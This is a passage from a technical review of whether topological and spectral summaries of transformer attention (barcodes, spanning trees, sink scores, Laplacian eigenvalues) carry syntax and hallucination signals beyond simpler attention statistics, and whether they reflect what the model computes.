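where αᵏᵢⱼ is the attention from word i to word j in head k, and wₖ and uₖ are learned weights. This probe found the correct parent for 61% of words, and 77% when the weights could also depend on the two words. With attention from a BERT whose weights were random apart from its word and position vectors, the second version got only 30%. The syntax is therefore in the trained attention, but spread over many heads. The formula works by adding up what different heads contain about the same pair of words. Barcodes make this impossible, because they don't record which words a link joins.

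The H0 tree is also a worse candidate for a parse than the trees Htut and colleagues tested, because it normally includes the special tokens. In a head where every word attends to the separator, the tree has no links between words, so it contains none of the parse.

Htut and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on CoLA, which had little effect on the trees or on the individual relations. For example, accuracy on direct objects went from 86.4% to 84.2%. Fine-tuning on CoLA considerably improves the topological acceptability classifiers, but probably not by making the spanning trees look more like parses.

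### Strong attention that isn't syntactic

A spanning tree keeps the strongest links, whether or not they reflect syntax. In *Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax*, Jian and Reddy (2022) point out that two words may attend to each other because they refer to the same thing or have similar meanings. In one of their examples, the tree links "victim" to the article before "suspect" instead of to the verb "attacked".

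Jian and Reddy's remedy relies on the idea that replacing a word with another of the same category leaves the syntax unchanged. In a sentence about kids who run in a park, "girls" can replace "kids" and "play" can replace "run". They used BERT to generate replacements for each word, averaged the attention over the resulting sentences and built the spanning tree from the average. Averaging should weaken links that depend on a particular word and preserve syntactic ones.

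On 1,000 English sentences, trees from layer 10 of BERT contained 44.3% of the correct links without substitution and 46.4% with ten substitutions per word. The improvement was larger on sentences such as "The pilot that the minister likes cooks", where another noun stands between the subject and its verb. In these sentences, the share of subject–verb links found rose from 71.1% to 79.5%.

The overall gain from substitution is small, so word choice explains only a little of the difference between attention trees and parses. Substitution can't remove attention that depends on position, because the replacement word has the same position as the original. The choice of grammar affects the score more than substitution does. Under a scheme in which other words depend on function words such as "that" and "in", the same trees contained 56.0% of the correct links without substitution and 59.0% with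 it. A tree can therefore score low and still be linguistically meaningful.

H0 features keep only the strengths of the links in a head's spanning trees, not which words they connect, so they would lose most of the syntax even if the trees were perfect parses. In "Anna saw the man with the telescope", "with the telescope" can modify either "man" or "saw". The two parses differ in one link, and if that link is equally strong in both, the H0 bars are the same.

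### Decodable information and the model's own use of it

A successful probe shows that the features contain information, but not that the model uses it. Barcodes make that inference even less direct, because BERT uses attention weights in its calculation but never computes a barcode. A failed probe doesn't show that the attention matrix lacks the information, since the barcode may have discarded it.

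*Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers* (2020) describes models trained so that half or all of their heads put most of their attention on predefined patterns. Some of these models predicted hidden words better than ordinary ones, although none of their heads was good at linking a phrase to an earlier mention of the same person or thing. Clark and colleagues had found a BERT head that picks a correct earlier mention 65% of the time, but such a head is evidently not necessary for good language modelling. They argue that finding a relation in a head is informative about what BERT has learned, even if the model doesn't always use that head for its predictions.

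There is some evidence that models use syntactic heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes work by Chen and colleagues on BERT-like models, in which such heads appear suddenly during training and are crucial to the linguistic abilities that develop afterwards. This is stronger evidence than a probe result because it connects the heads to later behaviour. But it concerns heads that link particular words, and H0 features leave out which words are linked.

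A trained probe can also learn syntax itself, a concern that Jian and Reddy raise about parsing from BERT's vectors. Training the same probe on a model with random weights helps check for this, because the probe has the same opportunity to learn but the attention contains no learned syntax. Clark and colleagues' probe scored 77% with trained weights and only 30% with random ones, which is reassuring. The topological studies of syntax have no equivalent control.

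### Newer models and discourse

No published work appears to probe the topology of attention for syntax or discourse in models from 2025 or 2026. Researchers who recently applied topological methods to decoders, including Bazarova and colleagues and Samaga and colleagues, tried to detect made-up or unsupported answers and didn't test for linguistic properties.

Discourse has received little attention even in older models. The closest SentEval task involves two clauses in the wrong order, and Conneau and colleagues say it often requires an understanding of discourse. Kushnareva and colleagues don't give separate results for it. *Probing for Bridging Inference in Transformer Language Models* (2021) examined one discourse relation, bridging, in each of BERT's 144 heads, but it used raw attention weights rather than topological features. Bridging is the link between, for example, "the door" and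 a house mentioned earlier. The study measured attention in both directions between the two expressions, at distances of up to ten sentences.

The nearest recent result concerns graph structure rather than syntax. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) gave language models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen3, written descriptions of graphs and inspected their attention maps. In some middle layers, some heads showed a sawtooth pattern that matched how the links are grouped by starting node. The paper takes this as evidence that the models reconstruct the graph internally. If the description lists each node's links together, though, a head that attends mainly to nearby text about the same node could produce a similar pattern.

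The sawtooth was much weaker than the attention sink in the same maps. This would be a problem for topological probes of decoders, because H0 bars that mostly measure attention to the sink can miss a structure visible in the attention map.

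## Comparisons with simpler attention statistics

If the H0 bars of a head mostly measure how strongly its tokens attend to a sink token, the average attention on that token should work about as well. The most direct test is to change only the summary of the attention matrix and keep the texts, model and classifier the same. Fine-tuning, easy texts or a strong classifier would then help both summaries, so none of them could explain a difference in performance between them. Most of the acceptability studies instead compared topological features with the model's own output, which can show that attention contains useful information but not that topology is needed to extract it.

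A tie in a matched comparison is harder to interpret than a win, because topological features and simpler statistics can produce the same score from different information. To show that topology adds information to the simpler statistics, researchers would also have to give the classifier both sets of features and check whether the score rises.

### Barcodes and averages on CoLA

In November 2026 AlMarri ran a matched comparison on acceptability judgements. The attention came from a BERT that had trained on CoLA for one epoch. The H0 features were the ten summaries of bar lengths per head, or 1,440 numbers per sentence. From the same 144 matrices, AlMarri also computed four simple statistics per head, or 576 numbers per sentence:

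- the entropy of a row, averaged over rows, which is high when tokens spread their attention evenly
- the average weight that tokens put on themselves
- the largest weight in a row, averaged over rows
- the average absolute difference between the two weights of a pair of tokens

A logistic regression with identical settings, and no tuning, received one set or the other. AlMarri first removed repeated sentences, sentences with conflicting labels and 18 evaluation sentences that BERT had already seen in training. This left 8,517 sentences for fitting the classifiers, 521 in-domain sentences for evaluation and 497 out-of-domain ones. The MCCs, with 95% intervals, were:

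| Classifier | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H0 features | .585 (.508 to .661) | .438 (.352 to .519) |
| Attention statistics | .639 (.562 to .708) | .508 (.425 to .583) |
| Fine-tuned BERT | .599 (.525 to .674) | .545 (.464 to .623) |
| Number of tokens | 0 | 0 |
| Words, characters and word length | 0 | 0 |

The attention statistics scored higher than the H0 features on both sets while using 40% as many numbers. The difference in accuracy amounts to about 12 sentences in-domain and 15 out-of-domain. Both length classifiers labeled every sentence acceptable, so their MCCs are 0.

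Overlapping intervals don't settle whether two classifiers differ, because both are tested on the same hard sentences. AlMarri therefore also reports intervals for the differences, computed from 2,000 resamples of the sentences. Out-of-domain, the H0 features scored .107 below BERT, with an interval from .041 to .174 below. They scored .070 below the attention statistics, with an interval from .140 below to .001 above. When a stricter filter removed two more out-of-domain sentences, the upper end of the interval for the attention statistics fell to .002 below, so whether that gap counts as statistically significant depends on those two sentences. In-domain, both intervals include zero.

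The choice of publications adds further uncertainty. The out-of-domain sentences come from six of them, and BERT's own MCC ranges from .104 on one to .711 on another. When AlMarri resampled whole publications instead of sentences, BERT's out-of-domain interval widened from .464–.623 to .290–.673. The gap between the H0 features and the statistics might also vary this much, but AlMarri couldn't check. The feature tables, the fitted classifiers and their predictions for individual sentences are missing from the records, so nobody can recompute the scores of either attention-based classifier. (AlMarri did recompute BERT's scores from its saved predictions, and refitted the length classifiers.)

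The result is fairly good evidence that these H0 features have no advantage, and weaker evidence that they are worse. Identical settings can favour one feature set over another, and the 1,440 strongly related H0 features may need a larger penalty on the coefficients than the 576 simple statistics do. The simple statistics also include self-attention and the difference between directions, which the H0 features leave out. Dropping the four statistics one at a time would show which of them matters, but AlMarri reports no such test.

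The comparison also covers only one English dataset, one BERT and one way of symmetrising attention (the mean), and it leaves out loops. Since BERT had already learned from the labels, the comparison may mostly show which summary better preserves BERT's decision. A frozen BERT would give a cleaner test of whether topology captures acceptability.

### SinkProbe and MTop-Div

A larger comparison covers answers that language models make up. Binkowski and colleagues built a detector called SinkProbe from the sink score, which is the average attention that a token receives from itself and all later tokens:

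sᵢ = (aᵢᵢ + aᵢ₊₁,ᵢ + … + a_T,ᵢ) / (T − i + 1)

Here T is the number of tokens. (The paper divides by T − i, which would be zero for the last token.) SinkProbe sorts the scores in each head from highest to lowest and gives the top k to a logistic regression, without recording which tokens they belong to.

The study covers seven datasets and four models. GPT-4.1 judged whether each answer matched the reference, except on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, where a program checked the result. All the trained detectors used the same kind of logistic regression and the same five-fold split of the answers. One of them took MTop-Div as input, which is the length of the forest that attaches an answer to its prompt. TOHA instead averages MTop-Div over at most ten selected heads, so the experiment compares two summaries of attention and its scores don't measure how well TOHA works.

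SinkProbe had the highest ROC AUC in 23 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Each cell gives the score for MTop-Div, then the one for SinkProbe:

| Dataset | Llama3.2-3B | Phi3.5 | Llama3.1-8B | Mistral-Nemo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | .816 / .845 | .845 / .854 | .803 / .824 | .813 / .811 |
| HaluEvalQA | .846 / .847 | .835 / .846 | .881 / .890 | .837 / .849 |
| NQ-Open | .754 / .758 | .818 / .821 | .772 / .789 | .776 / .787 |
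| SQuADv2 | .764 / .769 | .780 / .764 | .787 / .798 | .770 / .790 |
| TriviaQA | .827 / .835 | .866 / .877 | .874 / .883 | .865 / .878 |
| TruthfulQA | .757 / .785 | .797 / .761 | .775 / .778 | .811 / .821 |
| UMWP | .735 / .757 | .872 / .896 | .809 / .879 | .841 / .876 |

(The .883 for Llama3.1-8B on TriviaQA follows from SinkProbe's reported lead of 1.0%.) SinkProbe beats MTop-Div in 25 of the 28 cases, but its average lead is .012, or .008 if the word problems of UMWP are excluded. On the small datasets, such leads are well within the variation between folds. On GSM8K, for example, which has 138 to 329 wrong answers per model, MTop-Div's scores have standard deviations of .026 to .062.

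SinkProbe also had two advantages. First, MTop-Div gives one number per head, or 672 for Llama3.2-3B, while SinkProbe with k = 100 gives up to 67,200. Second, Binkowski and colleagues report SinkProbe's results with the best of nine values of k for each dataset and model, which was 100 in half of the cases, whereas MTop-Div has no such setting to adjust. They find that a k below 10 works nearly as well, but SinkProbe improves markedly between k = 2 and k = 5, so its small lead over MTop-Div might disappear with one number per head.

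MTop-Div scores higher than Laplacian eigenvalues, which are also simple statistics, in 20 of the 28 cases and ties in one. Lookback Lens compares the average attention on the answer so far with the average on the prompt, and MTop-Div scores higher than it in 15 cases, lower in 12 and the same in one. Most of these datasets supply no source document, so they don't test the situation MTop-Div was designed for, but the results give no evidence that a spanning forest detects anything that averages don't.

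Jalilifard and colleagues ran a related comparison with features that they call topological but that are effectively simple attention statistics. They define the outgoingness of two linked tokens as the sum of their out-degrees. A token's out-degree is the total weight of its links to other tokens, which equals 1 minus its attention to itself because each row of the attention matrix sums to 1. Their detector uses percentiles of outgoingness and the entropy of the attention weights, and its best version adds average self-attention. With a linear classifier and a set-up copied from the work on Laplacian eigenvalues, these features outperformed the eigenvalues on TruthfulQA and NQ-Open.

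### What Laplacian eigenvalues measure

The Laplacian is a matrix whose eigenvalues describe how well connected a graph is. In *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps*, Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues (2025) suspected that models make things up when a bottleneck disturbs the flow of information between tokens, and that these eigenvalues would reveal such bottlenecks. Their detector, LapEigvals, uses the matrix L = D − A, where A is the attention matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of the tokens' sink scores.

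In a decoder, the eigenvalues of L turn out to be very simple. No token attends to a later one, so A has only zeros above the diagonal, and so does L. The eigenvalues of such a matrix are its diagonal entries, because the determinant of L − λI is the product of the terms ℓᵢᵢ − λ. Hence

λᵢ = sᵢ − aᵢᵢ

For any causal attention matrix, each eigenvalue exactly equals a token's sink score minus its self-attention. This doesn't hold for BERT, whose attention matrices have weights on both sides of the diagonal.

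The following invented decoder head has four tokens:

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention from A | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from B | .80 | .20 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from C | .60 | .30 | .10 | 0 |
| Attention from D | .50 | .20 | .10 | .20 |
| Sink score | .725 | .233 | .10 | .20 |
| Self-attention | 1.00 | .20 | .10 | .20 |
| Eigenvalue | −.275 | .033 | 0 | 0 |

Token A is an obvious sink but has the smallest eigenvalue. The first token of a decoder can attend only to itself, so its self-attention is always 1 and its eigenvalue is s₁ − 1, which is never positive. LapEigvals keeps only the k largest eigenvalues, so in a long text it may well drop the strongest sink. The identity shows that sink scores contribute to the eigenvalues, but it does not show that LapEigvals works by measuring the main sink.

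The same reasoning applies to two other features, the eigenvalues of a decoder's attention matrix and the logarithm of its determinant. The eigenvalues are the self-attention weights, and the log-determinant is the sum of their logarithms. These were the attention baselines in the 2025 study, where LapEigvals had the best score in 14 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. With Llama3.2-3B on CoQA, for example, LapEigvals had a ROC AUC of .812, compared with .724 for the eigenvalues of the attention matrix. The study therefore showed that the attention that tokens receive from other tokens adds information beyond their attention to themselves. SinkProbe, which does not subtract self-attention, scored higher than LapEigvals in 26 of the 28 cases in the later study.

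### When the spanning tree measures only the sink

Binkowski and colleagues also argue that MTop-Div depends on sinks, but they give no identity in this case. They reason that a sink has strong links, which mean short distances, so sinks probably often appear in the tree. This is plausible, but a sink can appear in the tree and still contribute only some of the tree's length, since other answer tokens may connect through one another.

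There is a case in which the argument becomes exact. Suppose that every token after the first puts at least half of its attention on the first token. No other link can then have a weight above .5, so the tree connects every token directly to the first one. Each H0 bar is 1 minus a token's attention to the sink, and for n tokens the bars add up to

H0S = n(1 − s₁)

In the example above, the bars are .2, .4 and .5, and both sides equal 1.1. In such a head, H0S depends only on the length of the text and a single sink score. There are also no loops, as with any sink this strong.

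Under the same condition, MTop-Div per answer token is 1 minus the average attention weight from the answer tokens to the first token. This differs slightly from the sink score, which also counts attention from the prompt.

The share of attention on the first token varies greatly between heads and models, so only some heads meet the condition. Where no token attracts half of the attention, the tree can contain information about other links. Removing the first token, rescaling the rows and recomputing MTop-Div would show how much of the MTop-Div score comes from the sink. Neither paper by Binkowski and colleagues reports such a test.

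In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) studied the connection between sinks and topology by computing persistent homology from the attention of several models on 500 Wikipedia sentences of 6 to 50 tokens. They also kept only the weights above .1 and measured how closely each resulting graph resembled a star, with 1 being a perfect star.

| Measure | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | XLM-RoBERTa |
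| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type of model | decoder | decoder | encoder |
| Loops, early layer | 0 | 0 | 19.69 |
| Loops, final layer | 0 | 0 | 3.11 |
| Likeness to a star, early / middle / late layers | .97 / .96 / .93 | .78 / .93 / .88 | .85 / .95 / .94 |

Ruscio and colleagues interpret sinks as reference points that let a model compare the positions of tokens, and they attribute the different patterns to the way each model encodes position. A dominant first token would produce Llama's star-like graphs and lack of loops. But Ruscio and colleagues don't explain how they symmetrised the attention. In a decoder, attention above the diagonal of the matrix is zero, so software that read only that half would find every distance equal to 1 and never report a loop. If the reported absence of loops is correct, loop features are of little use in these decoders, at least for short sentences and in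 the layers reported.

A token can receive high attention without being a typical sink, which contributes little to a head's output. Binkowski and colleagues found that the highest sink score in a head nearly always belongs to a prompt token, typically the one that marks the beginning of the text, while lower-ranked scores come increasingly from the answer. A sparse version of the classifier kept only 1% to 4% of the scores. It put much of its weight on the middle layers, where the heads' outputs for the tokens concerned also differed in size between wrong and correct answers. Binkowski and colleagues conclude that the useful signal comes from heavily attended tokens with long value vectors, which contribute a lot to a head's output. They describe the pattern as a correlation that doesn't hold in every layer. The signal shared by these detectors might therefore be concentrated attention in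 general, including attention to tokens that strongly affect the output.

### Results in favour of graph structure

Three studies suggest that something more complex than averages can help, though none of them isolates persistent homology.

Voronkova and colleagues come closest, with their detector for faulty code. It uses divergences based on loops as well as components, and they compared it with LapEigvals and the two features based on self-attention. For DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B the ROC AUCs were:

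| Features | HumanEval | MBPP | BigCodeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Topological features and self-attention | .864 | .812 | .692 |
| LapEigvals | .817 | .776 | .646 |
| Log-determinant | .788 | .773 | .675 |
| Eigenvalues of the attention matrix | .751 | .759 | .676 |
| Length of the generated code | .585 | .554 | .547 |

The detector's lead over LapEigvals on BigCodeBench is statistically significant across models (p = .017). The folds kept all solutions to a problem together, so the classifier couldn't recognise problems from training. Length alone also does poorly. But the detector also receives average self-attention from every head, so the gain could come from topology, self-attention or both. Testing the detector without the divergences would separate these possibilities.

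Viganò, Melzi and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of Attention*, argue that ordinary spectral measures confuse sinks with the movement of information. The singular values of an attention matrix show the problem. If all n tokens attend only to the first one, the largest squared singular value is n, so the head appears very active although it sends the same content to every position. Their solution is to weight each token by the average attention it receives. If M is the diagonal matrix of these averages, they use the eigenvalues of

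D = M⁻¹AᵀA / n

The largest eigenvalue is always 1 and represents content that is the same for all tokens. The other eigenvalues show how much of the variation between tokens the head preserves. Viganò and colleagues summarise all the eigenvalues with the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / (n Σλ²), which estimates the share of independent directions that the head passes on. The ratio is 1 if every token attends only to itself, and 1/n if every token attends only to the first token.

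Across the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, this measure depended less on the sink score than row entropy did, and it tracked the variety in a head's output more closely. A Laplacian measure depended on the sink score least. That fits the effect of subtracting self-attention and is another reason to doubt that LapEigvals mainly measures sinks.

They then tested the measure in a detector of unreliable answers that needs no labels. At each step, the detector updates its confidence as

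cₜ = .2 pₜ + .8 sₜ cₜ₋₁

where pₜ is the probability of the new token and sₜ is some signal from attention. Changing only that signal gives a nearly matched comparison. The scores below are prediction rejection ratios, which measure how much average quality improves when the detector discards the answers it trusts least. Random discarding scores 0 and perfect discarding scores 1.

| Attention signal, Llama-3.1-8B | Question answering | Summaries |
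| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention to the previous token | .368 | .414 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | .328 | .410 |
| Log-determinant | .328 | .417 |
| Participation ratio | .383 | .507 |

The gain on summaries is large, but it didn't fully carry over to another model. With Qwen2.5-7B, the participation ratio scored .358 on summaries and .372 on questions, while attention to the previous token scored .332 and .394. The weighting also matters less than the theory suggests. When Viganò and colleagues replaced the attention-based weights with ones that depend only on a token's position, the Llama score was .477 on summaries and .403 on questions. Equal weights for all tokens scored .420 and .366, so position alone gives about two thirds of the improvement on summaries and does better on questions.

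Viganò and colleagues also trained classifiers on the 16 largest eigenvalues of D and compared them with LapEigvals. The new features had a ROC AUC of .845 against .810 on TruthfulQA and were level on GSM8K, but scored .028 lower on CoQA and .019 lower on TriviaQA. They conclude that the spectrum contains information "not reducible to scalar attention statistics". These results don't establish that, because LapEigvals is itself a sorted list of simple statistics and does equally well overall. The appropriate test would be to train one classifier on both sets of features.

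The third study, *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025), trains a graph neural network called CHARM on the attention graph instead of using fixed summaries. Each token starts with its self-attention weights in all heads, and each link has its attention weights in all heads. In each layer of CHARM, a token combines its own numbers with messages from the tokens it attends to. Frasca and colleagues prove that one such layer can approximate Lookback Lens as closely as desired for texts of limited length. They prove the same for the log-determinant feature, as long as no self-attention weight gets too close to zero.

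CHARM detected hallucinated tokens with a ROC AUC of .748 on questions with a source document and .754 on news summaries, compared with .719 and .744 for a tuned Lookback Lens. On whole answers, an attention-only version of CHARM beat LapEigvals on film facts (.803 against .729) and arithmetic (.765 against .736) but scored lower on a gender bias test (.704 against .741). A much simpler feature, the average self-attention of the tokens that each token attends to, scored .774 on arithmetic, higher than the attention-only version.

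Frasca and colleagues tested whether the graph matters by removing it and retraining the network. The score fell from .754 to .708 on news summaries and from .817 to .806 on arithmetic, where the best version also used the model's internal vectors. However, removing the graph also removes all the attention weights between different tokens, so the drop shows that those weights are useful but not that their arrangement matters. A better control would keep the weights and shuffle which tokens they connect.

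CHARM's success also provides little evidence about barcodes, because its network keeps information that barcodes discard: which tokens a link joins, the link's direction, and whether two heads link the same pair. If arrangement turns out to matter, persistent homology may not be the best way to capture it.

### Comparisons that are still missing

Comparisons with simpler statistics are most lacking for machine-generated text. The main evidence for topological features on this task is still the 2021 experiments by Kushnareva and colleagues, and nobody appears to have repeated them with row entropy, average maximum weight, self-attention or attention to the separator in place of the barcodes. This would be easy to do, because only the features would need to change. It could also settle whether the lower H0S of human text reflects anything more than stronger attention to separators.

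Recent work doesn't fill this gap. Nourbakhsh and colleagues didn't compare their image-based detector with barcodes or with simple statistics of the same attention maps. Frasca and colleagues mention detecting machine-generated text only as a possible future use of their network.

Loops need to be tested separately. Simple statistics are least able to reproduce H1 with filled triangles, but AlMarri left it out and SinkProbe's comparison covers only a spanning forest. SinkProbe's baselines also omit the detector by Samaga and colleagues, which follows loops across layers, although the two studies share several datasets.

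The obvious alternative to MTop-Div on selected heads is to average each answer token's largest attention weight on an earlier token. The same 100 labelled answers could be used to select the heads, and this would not require a graph.

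## Tests of whether the features reflect what the model computes

A topological feature could outperform every simpler statistic and still be a by-product of the computation. To show that it reflects the mechanism, researchers would have to change the attention structure that the feature measures and find that the model's output changes in the predicted way. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) ranks the possible evidence from weakest to strongest: a correlation, information that a probe can decode, an effect of an intervention, an effect specific to one task, and an account of what the component computes. Nearly all the evidence on topological features of attention is of the two weakest kinds.

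In a fine-tuned BERT, some highly predictive features come mostly from attention weights that can't affect the prediction. The output layer uses only the classification token's final vector. In the last layer, that vector depends only on the classification token's own row of each attention matrix. The other rows affect only vectors that the output layer doesn't use. In an 11-token sentence, replacing the other ten rows in every last-layer head would leave the prediction unchanged, but could completely change the barcodes. The single component that recovered most of BERT's judgement in Cherniavskii and colleagues' experiments comes mainly from the last layer.

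### Pruning the classifier's input

Perez and Reinauer ranked BERT's heads by their influence on the convolutional network that classifies the heads' persistence images. They computed the gradient of the network's output with respect to each pixel, which measures how much the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. They then averaged the absolute gradients over each head's images and over many sentences, and trained new networks on the images from the top-ranked heads only. The accuracies, in per cent, with BERT fine-tuned for four epochs, were:

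| Heads kept | CoLA | IMDB | Spam | SST-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 144 | 81.2 | 89.4 | 99.9 | 89.8 |
| 30 | 82.4 | 89.3 | 100 | 89.9 |
| 10 | 81.0 | 89.0 | 99.8 | 88.9 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 88.6 | 95.5 | 89.5 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 84.8 | 94.4 | 85.8 |
| 1 | 79.4 | 77.2 | 94.3 | 85.9 |

With only the ten best heads, the network scores within about a point of the full 144-head network on all four datasets. On CoLA, two heads are enough to match the full network, and they classify about nine more sentences correctly. But the top heads aren't necessary. A network trained on CoLA without the ten best heads still got 80.9%, and one without the best 30 got 80.4%. Perez and Reinauer don't report results for ten randomly chosen heads, which would show how much the ranking contributes.

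This procedure removes heads from the classifier's input, but all 144 still run when BERT reads the sentence. The top-ranked heads are mostly in deep layers, where the queries and keys are computed from vectors that earlier heads helped to produce, so the barcodes of two heads can depend on many others. Finding out which heads BERT needs requires removing them from BERT and measuring its accuracy, as *Self-Attention Attribution* (2020) does. *Self-Attention Attribution* found that the important heads were roughly the same across datasets with similar tasks. Perez and Reinauer's ranking for CoLA did not carry over to film reviews, where using CoLA's ten best heads reduced accuracy on IMDB to 70.7%. They don't report whether a ranking carries over between their two sets of film reviews, which would be a closer comparison because the tasks are similar.

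Proskurina and colleagues call a head "agreeing" if its features push the topological classifier towards the correct label and "disagreeing" if they push it towards the wrong one. They calculate this from the classifier's weights, so a disagreeing head doesn't necessarily contribute to BERT's own errors.

Experiments on other models show that a head's attention pattern can be a poor indicator of its importance. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) compared ways of ranking the heads of Qwen3-8B on a retrieval task. With all heads active, the model scored .401 for overlap with the reference answers. Disabling the 50 heads that contributed most to the output reduced the score to 0. Disabling 50 heads chosen by which tokens they attend to reduced it to .292 or .337, depending on the data used for the ranking, and disabling randomly chosen heads left it above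 .35.

*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) reports a more extreme result in Geneformer, a BERT-like model of gene activity in single cells. Disabling the 50 heads whose attention best matched known gene regulation caused no significant loss, whereas disabling random heads did. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two first-layer heads in a transformer for tables. Their attention is equally concentrated, with a normalised entropy of .22, but only one of them has a large effect when disabled.

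### Attention to the separator token

Perez and Reinauer plotted the attention maps of their three best heads on ten acceptable and ten unacceptable sentences. Almost every map had most of its weight on the separator token. Clark and colleagues had suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has no function to perform, so it's surprising that these heads are so useful to a classifier. Perez and Reinauer take this as a sign that attention to the separator does more than keep a head inactive.

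Both views can be right, because a classifier can use the attention to the separator even if that attention adds nothing to the head's output. Suppose a head's function applies to only some tokens. The other tokens might put .95 of their attention on the separator, which gives bars of length .05. A token to which the function applies might put only .25 there and spread the rest, which gives a bar of length .75 if no other link is stronger. The barcode then shows how often the head was active. Perez and Reinauer's gradients are consistent with this account. For acceptable sentences, most bars pushed the classifier towards "acceptable", but bars with lengths between about .7 and .8 generally pushed it the other way.

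Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, provide evidence that attention to the separator adds little to a head's output. They measure token j's contribution to the output for token i by the length aᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, where f(xⱼ) is token j's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it. In 992 Wikipedia passages, pre-trained BERT gave separators large weights, but their contributions were generally small because f(x) tended to be short where the weight was high. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −.69 for separators, −.34 for the classification token, −.25 for commas and full stops, and −.06 for all other tokens.

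However, Kobayashi and colleagues studied a pre-trained BERT, while Perez and Reinauer used one fine-tuned on CoLA. This fine-tuning changes the deep heads most, so the separator's vectors might be longer in their model. Measuring these vectors in the three selected heads would be simple and would show whether those heads contribute little when they attend to the separator.

*Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) studied a decoder and identified the heads through which an added vector, trained to convey a task, influences the output. Those heads attended less to the first token and more to the last few positions than randomly chosen heads did. The random heads mostly attended to the first token and did not respond to the added vector. In that model, strong attention to a sink therefore suggested that a head was not taking part in the task.

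### Altered inputs

Perez and Reinauer also tested their topological classifier on 89 film-review phrases from SST-2 that an automatic tool had altered so that BERT changed its label. The classifier, which takes its input from the same BERT, kept its original label for 46 of the phrases. With images from fewer heads, it kept its label for between 39 and 52. Perez and Reinauer conclude that the classifier is more robust than BERT.

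The comparison favours the topological classifier because the tool searched only for changes that would fool BERT. Any model whose errors differ somewhat from BERT's would resist some of these changes. A fair test would also alter phrases to fool the topological classifier and count how often BERT kept its label. Few of the altered reviews made sense, so keeping the original label isn't always correct.

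The classifier may still merely recover BERT's decision from its attention, even though it did not change its label every time BERT did. If the tool stopped as soon as BERT's label flipped, BERT was probably close to undecided about many of the altered phrases. A noisy copy of its decision would then match BERT's new label about half the time, and 46 out of 89 is close to half. Checking whether the classifier and BERT disagree mainly when BERT is unsure would help to settle this.

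The classifier is stable even though the barcodes, and the persistence images computed from them, change. For a single head, the size of the change in the images varied up to a hundredfold between phrases. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Topological Data Analysis to Characterize the Layers of Language Models*, studied such changes more systematically in BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, all fine-tuned on IMDB reviews. They measured the Wasserstein distance between topological features of the attention maps before and after word substitutions. In all three models, the changes were largest in the late layers and smaller, but still noticeable, in the early ones.

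A substituted word affects every later computation, so the large changes in late layers may be accumulated differences unrelated to the changed prediction. A comparison with substitutions that leave the prediction unchanged would help test this. Even then, the new word changes the token vectors, the attention and the output together, so this kind of experiment can't show that the attention changed the output.

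### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, different weights should produce a different one. They shuffled the weights at random and also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. The original weights also did not correlate strongly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the prediction changes when the word is removed.

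Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each text, which may yield weights that no trained model would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained entire models to make the same predictions with different attention. They also proposed giving a trained model's attention weights to a simple network and checking whether the weights improve its predictions.

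A topological classifier passes a similar test, because the original model's attention helps it classify texts. But this can't show whether the original model's prediction depends on that attention, which is what Jain and Wallace asked.

The dispute also suggests that the answer varies between tasks. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) trained models with very different attention weights and similar predictions for text classification, but could not do so for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. This failure may be due to the training method. If it isn't, predictions depend least on the exact attention weights in classification, which is the task in most of the topological benchmarks. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) takes the middle position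 that attention gives a partial explanation, which researchers have to confirm by intervening on the model.

The original experiments used mostly recurrent networks with a single set of attention weights per text, which doesn't form a graph, so their results don't apply directly to barcodes. However, barcodes computed from attention weights also leave out the value vectors. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found that tokens with low attention in GPT-2 can have much longer value vectors than tokens with high attention. For example, a weight of .1 on a vector of length 20 contributes twice as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1, but an attention graph would give the smaller contribution the stronger link. SinkProbe's results are another reason to take these lengths into account, since they seem to depend on heavily attended tokens with long value vectors.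 Building the graph from the lengths aᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖ instead of the weights could address this, although a long contribution can still have little effect if later layers don't use it.

### Interventions on connectivity

No one appears to have removed topologically selected heads from a model and measured the effect on its output, or edited attention to change a barcode while keeping simpler statistics fixed. AlMarri says the acceptability study did not evaluate causal interpretability. The closest experiments concern algebraic connectivity, a spectral measure that is zero for a graph in separate pieces and rises as the graph becomes harder to split.

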